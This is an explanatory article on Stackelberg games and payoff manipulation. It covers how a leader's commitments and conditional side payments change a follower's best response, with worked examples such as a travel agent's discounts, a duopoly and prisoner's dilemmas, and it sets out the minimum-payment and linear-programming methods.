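# Payoff manipulation in Stackelberg games: how a leader changes a follower's best response by giving up part of its own payoff

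## Leaders, followers and best responses

A travel agent earns a commission on each ticket she sells, and some airlines pay her much more than others. Her customer does not care about her commission and picks the flight that suits him. If that flight earns her little, she can use part of the larger commission on another flight to offer him a discount on it, and he may switch. In an example from Gupta and Schewe's *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* (2018), a 30-dollar discount raises the agent's return from 5 dollars to 70.

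Game theorists treat the agent and her customer as players in a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to an action first, and the follower sees it and then chooses what is best for him. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 to describe two firms sharing a market. Researchers now also apply it to governments setting taxes and subsidies, employers and their staff, and guards planning patrols that an attacker may be watching. In payoff manipulation, the leader also promises the follower part of her own payoff if he makes a particular choice.

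### Payoffs and commitment

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player in every combination of actions. With two players and a few actions each, the payoffs fit in a table called the payoff matrix. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the matrix below. The leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

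| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same moment. Up earns the row player one unit more than Down whichever column the other player picks, so she plays Up. The column player can work this out, so he plays Left, and each gets 1. The pair (Up, Left) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

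If she commits before he moves, his best response is the action that gives him the highest payoff given her commitment. That is Left if she has committed to Up and Right if she has committed to Down. Committing to Down therefore gets her 2 instead of 1, because he switches from Left to Right, even though Down gives her less than Up in both columns.

Conitzer points out that the leader achieves nothing by merely saying she will play Down. The follower knows she could still switch back to Up and get one unit more, so he would play Left anyway.

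### Stackelberg's duopoly

Stackelberg studied markets with only a few sellers. At the start of his book, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011), he observes that economists had settled accounts of monopoly and of competition among many sellers, but still disagreed about the cases in between. The simplest of these is a duopoly, a market with two sellers.

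Take two producers of the same good, with no costs. The price at which they can sell is 12 minus their total output, and each producer's payoff is her or his profit, output times price. Let the leader produce x and the follower y. The follower's profit is then y(12 − x − y). For a given x, this is largest where its slope in y, 12 − x − 2y, equals zero, which gives

y = (12 − x) / 2.

This formula is the follower's reaction function, which gives his best response to every output the leader might choose. He cuts his own output by half a unit for each unit she adds.

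If the two choose simultaneously, as in the older model of the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, each must be best responding to the other, and the only outputs that satisfy both conditions are 4 and 4. The price is 4 and each earns 16. If the leader moves first, she can put his reaction function into her own profit before she decides. What she maximises is

x(12 − x − (12 − x)/2) = x(12 − x)/2,

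which peaks at x = 6. He responds with 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 for her and 9 for him.

The leader gains because the follower reacts to her output. In the simultaneous game, his output stays fixed, so one more unit of hers lowers the price by 1. When he sees her output before choosing his own, he cuts his by half a unit for each unit she adds, so the price falls by only one half, and it becomes profitable for her to produce more than 4. The pattern does not depend on the number 12. For a demand intercept T and a cost c per unit, the University of Pisa's lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) derive outputs of (T − c)/2 for the leader and (T − c)/4 for the follower.

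| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One leads, one follows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both produce as leaders | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Her gain of 2 is small next to his loss of 7. He loses even though he is better informed than in the simultaneous game, since he now sees her output before choosing his own. *Backwards-induction outcome in a quantum game*, which restates the classical duopoly before altering it, notes that knowing more can make a player in a game worse off, which can never happen to a person deciding alone.

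A follower can earn more than the leader. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) proved that, for a broad class of symmetric duopolies, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than he would under simultaneous play. He gets less than under simultaneous play when the firms compete in quantities, but can get more than the leader when they compete in prices. Suppose two sellers of similar goods each sell 12 − 2(own price) + (rival's price) units, again at no cost. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one posts her price first, she charges about 4.29 and earns 32.1, while he undercuts her slightly and earns 33.2. Both earn more than under simultaneous play, but the follower gains more.

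Stackelberg doubted that a market with one leader and one follower would last. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, quote his prediction that the producer who first gave way "will make a new attempt to regain market dominance". If both producers act as leaders in the example above, total output reaches 12 and neither earns anything. Later game theorists mostly took the roles as given, but they kept the method of working backwards from the follower's choice to the leader's. The economist Eric Maskin, praising the translation of von Stackelberg's book, noted that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. In such an equilibrium, every player's plan must still be optimal at each later point of the game.

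### What the model assumes

The follower has to see the commitment. If the leader produces 6 in secret, the follower can't react to it, and the players are back in the simultaneous game, where the equilibrium outputs are 4 and 4.

The leader must also be unable to cut her output of 6 after the follower has settled on 3, because her most profitable output would then be 4.5, which would earn her 20.25 instead of 18. If he suspects that she can still cut back, he will not settle on 3 in the first place. Economists therefore look for leadership in things that are hard to undo, such as the accumulated stock and new production plant that Wako and Ohta mention.

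The commitment need not be complete, though. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies a leader who can rule out some of her actions without committing to one in particular. In its duopoly example, she can promise only that her output will fall within a certain range. She then produces the lowest amount in the range, because at every higher amount she would rather cut back. By the same reasoning, in the example here, a binding promise to produce at least 6 is as good for the leader as a promise to produce exactly 6.

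The third requirement is that the leader know the follower's payoffs, because she cannot use his reaction function without them. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) makes this point about Stackelberg games in general. If his unit cost is 3 but she believes it is zero, she produces 6 and earns 27, when producing 7.5 would have earned her about 28.1. This loss is small, but in a game with a handful of separate actions, a small mistake about his payoffs can mean that he chooses a different action from the one she expected.

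There is also an implicit assumption that the follower cannot commit to anything before the leader does. He might threaten to flood the market unless she limits her output to 4. But once she has put 6 on the market, flooding it would hurt him too, so in a single round she can ignore the threat.

### Seeing the action, or only the probabilities

So far the leader has committed to a single action, which is a pure strategy. With a mixed strategy, she commits to choosing among actions with stated probabilities. Whether mixing can help her depends on what the follower sees.

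If the follower sees the leader's actual action before responding, the leader gains nothing by mixing. The follower best responds to whichever action is drawn, so the leader's expected payoff is an average of what the pure commitments would have given her, and that average cannot exceed the best of them. For this reason, Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2025) consider only pure strategies for the leader in *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation*, where the follower observes the leader's action.

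The situation is different when the follower knows the probabilities of the leader's actions but must choose before he learns which one she has taken. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes followers who can observe how often the leader has taken each action over a long period, but not which action she takes in their own case. An attacker who has watched the guards for months is in roughly this position.

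If the leader in Conitzer's matrix commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower expects 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so he plays Right. Her expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, more than the 2 she gets from committing to Down. When he plays Right, she earns more from Up than from Down, so she does best to play Up as often as she can without making him switch to Left. As the probability of Up rises toward one half, her expected payoff approaches 2.5.

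At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, so the model needs a rule for ties. Under the strong convention he picks the action the leader likes best, which lets her reach 2.5 exactly. Under the weak convention he picks the one she likes least. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment under the strong convention, together with the follower's response to it.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) compared the leader's equilibrium payoffs from commitment, without side payments, with her payoffs in the simultaneous game. For two players and mixed commitments, they found her payoffs at least as high as in Nash equilibrium, and also as high as in correlated equilibrium, where the players coordinate through a shared signal. Part of the reason is that she can always commit to her Nash equilibrium strategy, and under the strong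 convention the follower's reply leaves her no worse off than in that equilibrium.

The guarantee holds only if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Suppose two people each show a coin and the follower wins whenever the coins differ. A leader who must show hers first loses every time, whereas she would win half the time if they showed them together. The guarantee also requires exactly two players, since von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the leader's best mixed commitment earns her exactly what she could have secured without it.

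Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a computer can find the best mixed commitment efficiently by solving one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the mixture that gives the leader the highest payoff among those to which that action is a best response. The leader then chooses the best of these mixtures.

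### Adding a payment

In all of this, the leader changes which row, or mixture of rows, the follower faces, but not the payoffs in the table. With payoff manipulation, she can change some of those payoffs.

Srisawad and colleagues use "payoff manipulation" to mean that a leader offers a follower some of her own payoff to change his best response. In the basic form, she commits to an action, names an action for him and promises him an amount c ≥ 0. If he takes the named action, she transfers c from her payoff to his; otherwise she transfers nothing. Stackelberg's original model is the special case in which c is always zero, so the option to transfer payoff cannot make the leader worse off.

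In the same matrix, the leader could commit to Up and promise to pay the follower 1 if he plays Right. This changes the cell (Up, Right) from 3, 0 to 2, 1. Left would also give him 1, so under the strong convention he plays Right and she keeps 2. She could also get 2 by committing to Down without paying anything, and the mixed commitment gives her more than either. Paying therefore gains her nothing in this game, though it can in others.

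The definition assumes that what she gives up is worth the same amount to him, which is reasonable for money and less so for other things. The promise has to bind her just as her action does, because after he has complied she would rather keep the money. (The phrase has a second use in the literature. In *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* the manipulator is the follower, who tells the leader something untrue about his own payoffs.)

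The leader's promised payment raises the follower's payoff from the action she wants, and it reduces her own payoff when he complies. A threat instead lowers his payoff from the actions she dislikes, and carrying it out may reduce her payoff if he defies her. Since c cannot be negative, he can always decline the offer and keep his guaranteed payoff, which is what he gets by best responding to her action as if she had offered nothing. The offer therefore cannot make him worse off, although her action can. In the duopoly, his guaranteed payoff is 9 once she has committed to 6, compared with the 16 he would earn if they chose simultaneously.

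The leader also does not change the rules of the game. In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies auctions and voting systems, the designer can decide what the participants may do and how their choices determine the outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that their leader has narrower powers, because she must accept the actions and base payoffs as given and can only give away her own payoff. Unlike the employer in the standard economic model of incentive pay, who typically takes no action of her own and cannot directly see what the employee did, the leader plays the game herself and gives up payoff in return for a choice that she can observe.

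## The smallest payment that changes the follower's choice

In the matrix below, from *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games*, the leader wants to reach the top left cell, where she gets 5.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |

If the leader commits to Up and offers nothing, the follower plays Right, because it gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 0. Committing to Down gets her no more than 0. If she instead commits to Up and promises him 1 for playing Left, Left is as good for him as Right, so he plays it under the strong convention, and she keeps 4.

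She had to promise the follower at least 1 to change his choice, and any more would have been unnecessary. She can read this amount off the table because there is only one follower, she knows his payoffs, she commits to a single action, and both players measure their payoffs in the same unit. The amount is harder to calculate with mixed strategies or payments in several goods.

### The minimum payment

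Write a for the leader's action and b for the follower's, and let u_L(a, b) and u_F(a, b) be their payoffs before any transfer. Once she has committed to a, his guaranteed payoff g(a) is the largest of his payoffs in row a. To make him choose b, she has to bring his payoff from b up to that level. The minimum payment is therefore

c(a, b) = g(a) − u_F(a, b).

It is zero if b is already his best response, and otherwise it equals what he gives up by playing b.

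The leader should pay the follower only if he plays b. Paying him for any other action would make that action more attractive, which could only raise the payment needed to get him to play b. An unconditional payment would raise all his payoffs equally, so it would cost her money without changing his choice.

After paying, the leader has u_L(a, b) − c(a, b), which is the same as

u_L(a, b) + u_F(a, b) − g(a).

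The first two terms are the joint payoff. A transfer moves payoff from one player to the other and leaves the total unchanged, and g(a) depends only on her own action. So once she has settled on a, she does best to buy the response with the largest joint payoff. The follower ends up with g(a) and she keeps everything above it. (*Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* contains a proof that this also holds when she commits to a mixture.)

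For a given a, paying therefore helps her only if some response has a larger joint payoff than the one he would choose unpaid, meaning that she gains more from the switch than he loses. In the matrix above, switching from Right to Left in the top row raises her payoff by 5 and lowers his by 1.

The leader can find the best offer by checking every outcome, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld do in their proof that the problem is easy to compute. For each cell, she adds the two players' payoffs and subtracts the follower's highest payoff in that row. The largest result in the table is the most she can earn, and she commits to that cell's row and buys that cell's response. In the example, the top row gives 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the bottom row gives 0 and −1, so she plays Up and buys Left. The running time grows in proportion to the number of cells. No correct method can be faster by more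 than a constant factor, because any cell might hold the best outcome and the method has to read them all.

A payment can be worth making in one row but not overall, as in Conitzer's matrix, so the leader has to check every row. Srisawad and colleagues call a game non-beneficial if the leader does best by paying nothing.

### The travel agent

The travel agent has no action to choose, so her example shows the effect of the payment by itself. The first two columns below come from *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games*. The customer's value is what the flight is worth to him minus the ticket price. All figures are in dollars.

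| Flight | Commission | Customer's value | Joint payoff | Minimum discount | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air India | 100 | 170 | 270 | 30 | 70 |
| German Wings | 50 | 100 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| Lufthansa | 120 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Ryan Air | 5 | 200 | 205 | 0 | 5 |
| US Airways | 100 | 150 | 250 | 50 | 50 |

Without a discount the customer flies Ryan Air, so his guaranteed payoff is 200. Lufthansa pays the agent the highest commission, but the customer dislikes that flight so much that the discount needed to sell it would use up the whole commission. The agent does best by selling Air India, which has the largest joint payoff. A 30-dollar discount gets the customer to switch, which raises the joint payoff from 205 to 270. The customer still gets 200, so the agent gets the entire 65-dollar increase.

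The leader could have offered a discount of up to 95 without ending up worse off, because she earns 95 more from Air India than from Ryan Air before any discount. She pays only 30 because she knows the follower's values and makes an offer that he can only accept or refuse. If she had to bargain with him, he might get a share of the remaining 65.

The discount she has to offer depends on how much he values each flight. If Air India, the flight she sells him, became worth 10 more to him, she could cut the discount to 20 and keep 80, so the gain would go to her. If his alternative, Ryan Air, became worth 10 more, she would have to raise the discount to 40 and would keep 60, so he would gain.

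*Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* shows how much a leader can expect to gain in a game of this kind when payoffs are random. Suppose the leader has one action, the follower has n, and every payoff is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let v_n be the expected maximum of n such draws.

Without payments the follower picks his own highest number and gets v_n on average. The leader gets 0 on average, because his choice has nothing to do with her payoffs. With payments he still gets v_n, but she now steers him to the action with the largest joint payoff. Each joint payoff is the sum of two independent draws, so it has variance 2, and the largest of them averages √2 · v_n. She keeps the difference:

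(√2 − 1) v_n ≈ 0.41 v_n.

With two actions, v_n is about 0.56, so the leader gains 0.23 on average. She gains about 0.64 with ten actions and about 1.04 with a hundred. More actions help her because one of them is more likely to suit both players, but the benefit grows slowly.

These averages include many games in which the leader pays nothing. With two actions, the follower's preferred response already has the larger joint payoff in three out of four games.

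### Paying a fixed share instead

The agent could also promise the customer a fixed percentage of her commission on whichever flight he books. The advantage is that she does not have to name a flight, and the customer gains some stake in her earnings. Sauerberg and Oesterheld mention several studies of learning agents that share a fixed fraction of their rewards regardless of the outcome.

Let the share be s. Air India is then worth 170 + 100s to him and Ryan Air 200 + 5s, so he switches when s reaches 30/95, or about 31.6 per cent. At that share, both flights are worth 201.58 to him. US Airways is worth 181.58, Lufthansa 117.89 and German Wings 115.79, so he would not choose any of them. The agent keeps 68.42 instead of 70.

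Giving him a larger share of her commission would not bring her a better sale. US Airways pays the same commission as Air India and is always worth 20 less to him, and he would not prefer Lufthansa to Air India even if she gave him her entire commission.

The fixed share costs her more because it also applies to Ryan Air, the flight she does not want him to take. It raises his payoff from Ryan Air by 1.58, and she has to match that increase on Air India. With the conditional discount, his payoff from Ryan Air stays at 200.

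The difference is small here only because Ryan Air pays so little commission. If the commission were 50 instead of 5, the share would have to be 30/50, or 60 per cent, and she would keep 40. That is less than the 50 she could earn by offering nothing and letting him fly Ryan Air. The conditional discount would still cost her 30 and leave her with 70.

In general, the share must be at least the minimum payment divided by the difference between the leader's payoffs from the two actions. The leader hands over that share of her payoff from the wanted action, which is more than the minimum payment whenever she would also earn something from the unwanted action.

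The comparison can reverse if the leader loses money on the unwanted action and the follower has to bear his share of the loss. Suppose she lost 20 on every Ryan Air booking. A 25 per cent share would then be enough, because it would add 25 to his payoff from Air India and take 5 from his payoff from Ryan Air. But taking the 5 is a penalty, and payoff manipulation as defined here allows only payments to the follower.

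### Whether the follower gains too

Writers on payoff manipulation often present it as good for both sides. Srisawad and colleagues say that it can raise the utility of both leader and follower, and they describe it as a sort of collaboration between rational agents. When they state the follower's benefit more exactly, they compare his payoff only with his guaranteed payoff at the same leader action. A leader who knows the follower's payoffs offers only the minimum payment, which leaves him with exactly that guaranteed payoff.

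The comparison also leaves out that a leader with several actions may choose a different one once she can pay, which the travel agent example could not show. The follower receives his guaranteed payoff g(a) whether or not she can pay, so her ability to pay changes his payoff by the difference between g at the new action and g at the old one. He can gain or lose from the change.

The duopoly shows how he can lose. Let the leader again produce x and the follower y, at a price of 12 − x − y and with no costs, but let her also promise him money for producing a particular amount. Joint profit depends only on total output, and it is largest, at 36, when the total is 6. His guaranteed payoff is his profit from best responding to x without a payment:

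g(x) = ((12 − x)/2)² = (12 − x)²/4.

If the leader produces 6 as before, the follower's guaranteed payoff is 9. She pays him 9 to produce nothing and keeps 27 instead of 18. Joint profit is at its maximum of 36, and he is as well off as before.

She can do still better by producing more. When he produces nothing, her profit after the payment is

x(12 − x) − (12 − x)²/4.

This expression has slope 18 − 2.5x, so it peaks at x = 7.2. The price is then 4.8 and total profit is 34.56. She needs to pay him only his guaranteed payoff, which has fallen to 5.76, so she keeps 28.8.

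| | Outputs | Her profit | His profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 6 and 3 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| She produces 6 and pays 9 | 6 and 0 | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| She produces 7.2 and pays 5.76 | 7.2 and 0 | 28.8 | 5.76 | 34.56 |

Joint profit peaks at an output of 6, so producing slightly more hardly changes it. The leader gains from the extra output only because it makes staying in the market less attractive to the follower. Near 6, each extra unit lowers his guaranteed payoff by about 3, and her payment to him falls by the same amount. She expands output to 7.2, where a further increase would reduce joint profit by as much as it reduces the payment.

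As in the game without payments, the leader must be unable to cut her output afterwards. If the follower expected her to return to 6 once he had agreed to produce nothing, he would demand a payment of 9 instead of 5.76.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied the same motive in contract theory, where a principal offers contracts to several agents at once. An agent who refuses gets his reservation utility, which may depend on what the principal agrees with the others. Segal wrote the principal's profit as total surplus minus the sum of the reservation utilities, and showed that she will give up some surplus to push them down. If her contracts cannot affect them, she chooses an efficient outcome. In the duopoly, the distortion appears with only one follower, because his guaranteed payoff depends on the leader's output. If g(a) were the same for every action, the leader would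 choose the outcome with the largest joint payoff in the whole table.

Joint payoff also includes only the players' payoffs. The two producers together earn more with payments than without, but their customers buy 7.2 units at a price of 4.8 instead of 9 units at a price of 3. Segal raises the same concern about mergers that form a monopoly, where an outcome that is efficient for the contracting parties may offer little benefit to anyone else.

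The follower can lose even when the leader has no interest in weakening his position. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | −10, 1 | 10, 0 |

Without payments, she avoids Down because he would play Left and she would lose 10. She plays Up, he plays Left, and they get 1 and 2. With payments, she can safely play Down by promising him 1 for playing Right, and she keeps 9. He gets 1, half of what he had before, even though the joint payoff has risen from 3 to 10, the highest in the table. He is worse off because she now plays Down, where his alternative to accepting the payment is worth less than what he got when she played Up.

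In a prisoner's dilemma it might seem that he must gain. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so a leader who can pay for cooperation ought to be able to help them both. One version in *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* has payoffs between 0 and 1, for instance these:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
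| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Without payments, both players defect and get 0.1. The leader's best offer is to commit to defecting and pay the follower 0.1 to cooperate, which is what he loses by cooperating when she defects. She then gets 0.9 and he still gets 0.1, so the whole gain goes to her. The article's solution is worse for her: she cooperates and pays him 0.1 to do the same, which gives her 0.8 and him 1. The article uses it to present the game as one in which both players gain almost as much as the payoffs allow.

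The follower gains from the leader's ability to pay him if cooperating with a defector lowers his payoff enough. In the article's other prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −8, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −10. The leader gets −2 whether she cooperates and pays the follower 1 to cooperate, or defects and pays him 2 to cooperate. He gets 0 in the first case and −8 in the second, so his payoff depends on how she breaks the tie. If a lone cooperator got −11 instead, she would have to pay him 3 to cooperate when she defected. She would then strictly prefer to cooperate, and he would get 8 more than he would without payments.

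Simulations suggest that on average the follower gains slightly from payments. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* reports follower payoffs for 100,000 random games at each of eight sizes, with a leader who could also play mixed strategies. When payoffs were whole numbers from −10 to 10, the follower's average payoff was higher with payments at every size, though usually by less than 0.2. When payoffs ranged continuously from 0 to 1, it was higher at six sizes and lower at two.

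One of the two exceptions, a fall from 0.68 to 0.18 in games with ten actions on each side, must be a mistake. The two sides' positions are symmetric in these games, so even a leader who wanted only to hurt the follower could not keep the follower's average below 0.5.

### Games in which paying is useless

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss, so u_L(a, b) + u_F(a, b) = 0 in every cell. After the minimum payment the leader is left with the joint payoff minus the follower's guaranteed payoff, which is now

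0 − g(a).

If the leader pays the minimum, she gets −g(a) whichever response b she buys in row a. If she offers nothing, the follower gets g(a) and she again gets −g(a). Offering more than the minimum leaves her with less. Since this is true of every row, the power to pay cannot raise her payoff.

The argument also works if the payoffs in every cell add up to some other constant, as when two players divide a fixed sum. It works for mixed strategies too, because the expected payoffs add up to the same constant.

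Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of matching pennies with a stake of 1. The follower gets 1 if the coins differ and −1 if they match, so the leader would have to pay him 2 to make him match her coin. She would win 1 and pay 2, which leaves her with −1, the same as if she paid nothing.

A leader also has no use for payments when the players' interests coincide, since the follower then chooses what she wants without being paid. The random games from the travel agent's case show what happens in between. Suppose that the two players' payoffs from the same action have correlation ρ, while different actions remain independent. The follower's unpaid choice then gives the leader ρv_n on average, and with payments she gets (√(2 + 2ρ) − 1)v_n. The power to pay is worth the difference,

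(√(2 + 2ρ) − 1 − ρ) v_n.

This is zero at ρ = −1, where the game is zero-sum, and at ρ = 1, where the players want the same thing. It is largest at ρ = −1/2, where it equals half of v_n. In games of this kind, payments are therefore worth most to the leader when the follower's interests are moderately opposed to hers. He then often prefers an action that is bad for her, but the actions still differ enough in joint payoff for her to find one worth paying him to take.

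## Committing to a mixed strategy and a payment together

In Conitzer's matrix, the leader got 2.5 by mixing between her two actions, but only 2 by committing to one action and paying. She could also combine the two, announcing the probabilities of her actions together with a payment for the response she wants. Gupta and Schewe (2015), in *It Pays to Pay in Bi-Matrix Games*, worked out the best such combination and named it the incentive equilibrium. They called the payment a bribe and the players "dictator" and "subject", but returned to "leader" and "follower" in their 2018 article.

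The leader commits to a mixed strategy and to a nonnegative payment for each follower action. The follower sees both but chooses his response before learning which action the leader has drawn. A response is stable if no other response would give him more, counting the payments. The incentive equilibrium is the combination of strategy, payments and stable response that gives the leader the most.

### A wider choice for the leader

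In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a Stackelberg game, this condition applies only to the follower, because the leader can commit to a strategy even if she would later like to change it. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore among the strategy combinations she can choose from. If she can also pay the follower, she keeps all of these options, because she can set every payment to zero.

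The best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller one, so the leader gets at least as much in an incentive equilibrium as from her best commitment without payments. That commitment in turn gives her at least as much as any Nash equilibrium.

A leader can gain nothing from commitment or nothing from payments, depending on the game. In Conitzer's matrix, payments add nothing to what she gets by commitment. In the matrix where she bought the cell worth 5, commitment gains her nothing unless she can also pay. Gupta and Schewe also mention the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. If they meet, the one who prefers that place gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they don't, both get nothing. The three Nash equilibria are worth 2/3, 1 and 2 to the leader. She can guarantee herself 2 by committing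 to her preferred place, so a payment wouldn't help her.

This ranking applies only to the leader's payoff. It holds only if she can commit to a mixed strategy, because a Nash equilibrium may be mixed, as in matching pennies.

### One linear program for each response

To find the incentive equilibrium, the leader takes the follower's actions one at a time and works out the cheapest way to get each of them. Let p(a) be the probability with which she plays action a, and let c be the payment for the response b that she is considering. In the version of Sauerberg and Oesterheld, she chooses the probabilities and c so as to

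maximise Σ p(a) u_L(a, b) − c

subject to

Σ p(a) u_F(a, b) + c ≥ Σ p(a) u_F(a, b′) for every other follower action b′,

Σ p(a) = 1, every p(a) ≥ 0, and c ≥ 0.

Each sum runs over the leader's actions. The first line is her expected payoff when the follower plays b, minus the payment. The second line requires b, with the payment, to be at least as good for him as any other action. The last line requires the probabilities to form a valid probability distribution and money to move only from her to him.

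The unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added, so this is a linear program. With c fixed at zero, it is the program that Conitzer and Sandholm used for commitment without payments. Their program for a particular response may have no solution, because some actions are never a best response. When the leader can pay, every program has a solution, because a large enough c satisfies all the constraints.

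The leader solves one program for each follower action and keeps the solution that gives her the highest payoff. If she has m actions and the follower has n, she solves n programs, each with m + 1 unknowns and n − 1 comparisons between the follower's actions. Computers can solve these programs efficiently. By contrast, finding a mixed Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and computer scientists expect no efficient general method for PPAD-complete problems.

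The programs restrict the follower to a single action, although the definition also allows him to mix. He would only mix between responses that are equally good for him, and the leader's payoff would be an average of her payoffs from those responses. At least one of those responses gives her the average or more, so she loses nothing by asking for that one.

Each program also contains only one payment, the one for b, instead of a payment for every response. If a solution included payments for other responses, the leader could cancel them and the follower would still play b, because his payoff from b would stay the same and his alternatives would become less attractive.

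The payment also doesn't have to depend on the leader's own action. She could promise the follower 1 only if he plays b and she draws a particular action. But he chooses before he knows the draw and cares only about his expected payoff, so a smaller payment whenever he plays b works equally well.

The program for b makes b a best response, but another response might be just as good for the follower and better for the leader. Under the strong convention, he would then play that one instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this does no harm, because the program for the other response can use the same mixture with no payment. Its solution is therefore at least as good for her, and she will find it when she compares the programs.

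The leader's payoffs appear only in the quantity she maximises, not in the constraints. If some of them rise and none fall, everything she could do before is still possible and gives her at least as much, so she cannot be worse off. This is not true of the follower's payoffs, as the travel agent's example showed.

### How mixing lowers the payment

For a given mixture p, the leader sets c just high enough to match the follower's best unpaid response. Write g(p) for his guaranteed payoff against the mixture. She is then left with

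Σ p(a) [u_L(a, b) + u_F(a, b)] − g(p).

The sum is the expected joint payoff from b. It is an average over her actions, so mixing cannot raise it above what her best single action would give. Mixing can therefore help her only by lowering g(p).

A follower who could see the leader's action before choosing would pick the best response to each action a. His expected payoff would be Σ p(a) g(a), where p(a) is the probability of a and g(a) is his best payoff against it. If he knows only the probabilities, he has to pick one response for all her actions. His expected payoff is then no higher, and it is strictly lower if no single response is best against every action she might draw. In that case the leader has a lower guaranteed payoff to match, and she keeps the difference.

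In Conitzer's matrix, the joint payoff from Right is 3 in both rows, so the leader does best by minimizing the follower's guaranteed payoff. That payoff is 1 if she commits to either row alone but only 1/2 if she mixes them evenly, which leaves her with 3 − 1/2 = 2.5. She pays him nothing, because Left and Right give him the same payoff against the even mixture.

If the follower has the same best response to all the leader's actions, g(p) is the average of the g(a), and the leader gains nothing by mixing.

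### Buying cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game of this last kind. In the earlier version from Gupta and Schewe with a payoff of −8 for mutual defection, the full matrix is:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −10 | −8, −8 |

Without payments, the follower defects whatever the leader commits to, so the leader's best commitment is also to defect. Both get −8, and committing first helps neither of them.

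Now suppose that she cooperates with probability p and wants him to cooperate. Cooperating gives him −p − 10(1 − p), and defecting gives him −8(1 − p). The payment has to cover the difference:

c ≥ p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

Her payoff is −p before the payment and −p − (2 − p) = −2 after it, whatever p is. The program for his other action, Defect, gives her −8, so she pays him to cooperate.

In Gupta and Schewe's solution, the leader cooperates with certainty and pays the follower 1, which leaves him with 0. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* describes this as the game's only incentive equilibrium, but the calculation above shows that every value of p is equally good for the leader. The follower's payoff is −8(1 − p), which ranges from −8 to 0. Their solution gives him the most, so it is what they call a friendly incentive equilibrium.

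Paid mutual cooperation is the leader's best choice only when cooperating lowers her payment by at least as much as she could gain by defecting while the follower cooperates. *Buying Optimal Payoffs in Bi-Matrix Games* presents it as the solution for a whole class of dilemmas, including this dilemma and the earlier one with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Gupta and Schewe give an arms race as an example with the same structure. The United States pledges not to build up its arms and offers Iran a trade advantage, or support for hosting an event such as the Olympic Games, if Iran also holds back. They think the payment is easier to arrange, since the two sides could involve a notary if the follower doubted he would get it. It is harder to make him believe the pledge. In the matrix above, if the leader broke her promise to cooperate, she would gain 1 and the follower would lose 9.

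### A game that needs both

Sauerberg and Oesterheld constructed a game in which the leader can get a positive payoff only by mixing and paying together:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Down** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Up gives the leader a payoff of −1 whatever the follower does, and Down always gives her more. If they choose simultaneously, she plays Down and he plays Middle, so she gets 0 and he gets 2. She gets a positive payoff only at (Down, Left), but Left is his worst response to Down.

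She does best to play Up with probability 1/3 and Down with probability 2/3, and to promise him 1 if the outcome is (Down, Left). His expected payoffs are then:

- Left: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × (0 + 1) = 2/3
- Middle: 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 2 = 2/3
- Right: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 2/3

All three are equal, so under the strong convention he plays Left. Her expected payoff is 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × (2 − 1) = 1/3.

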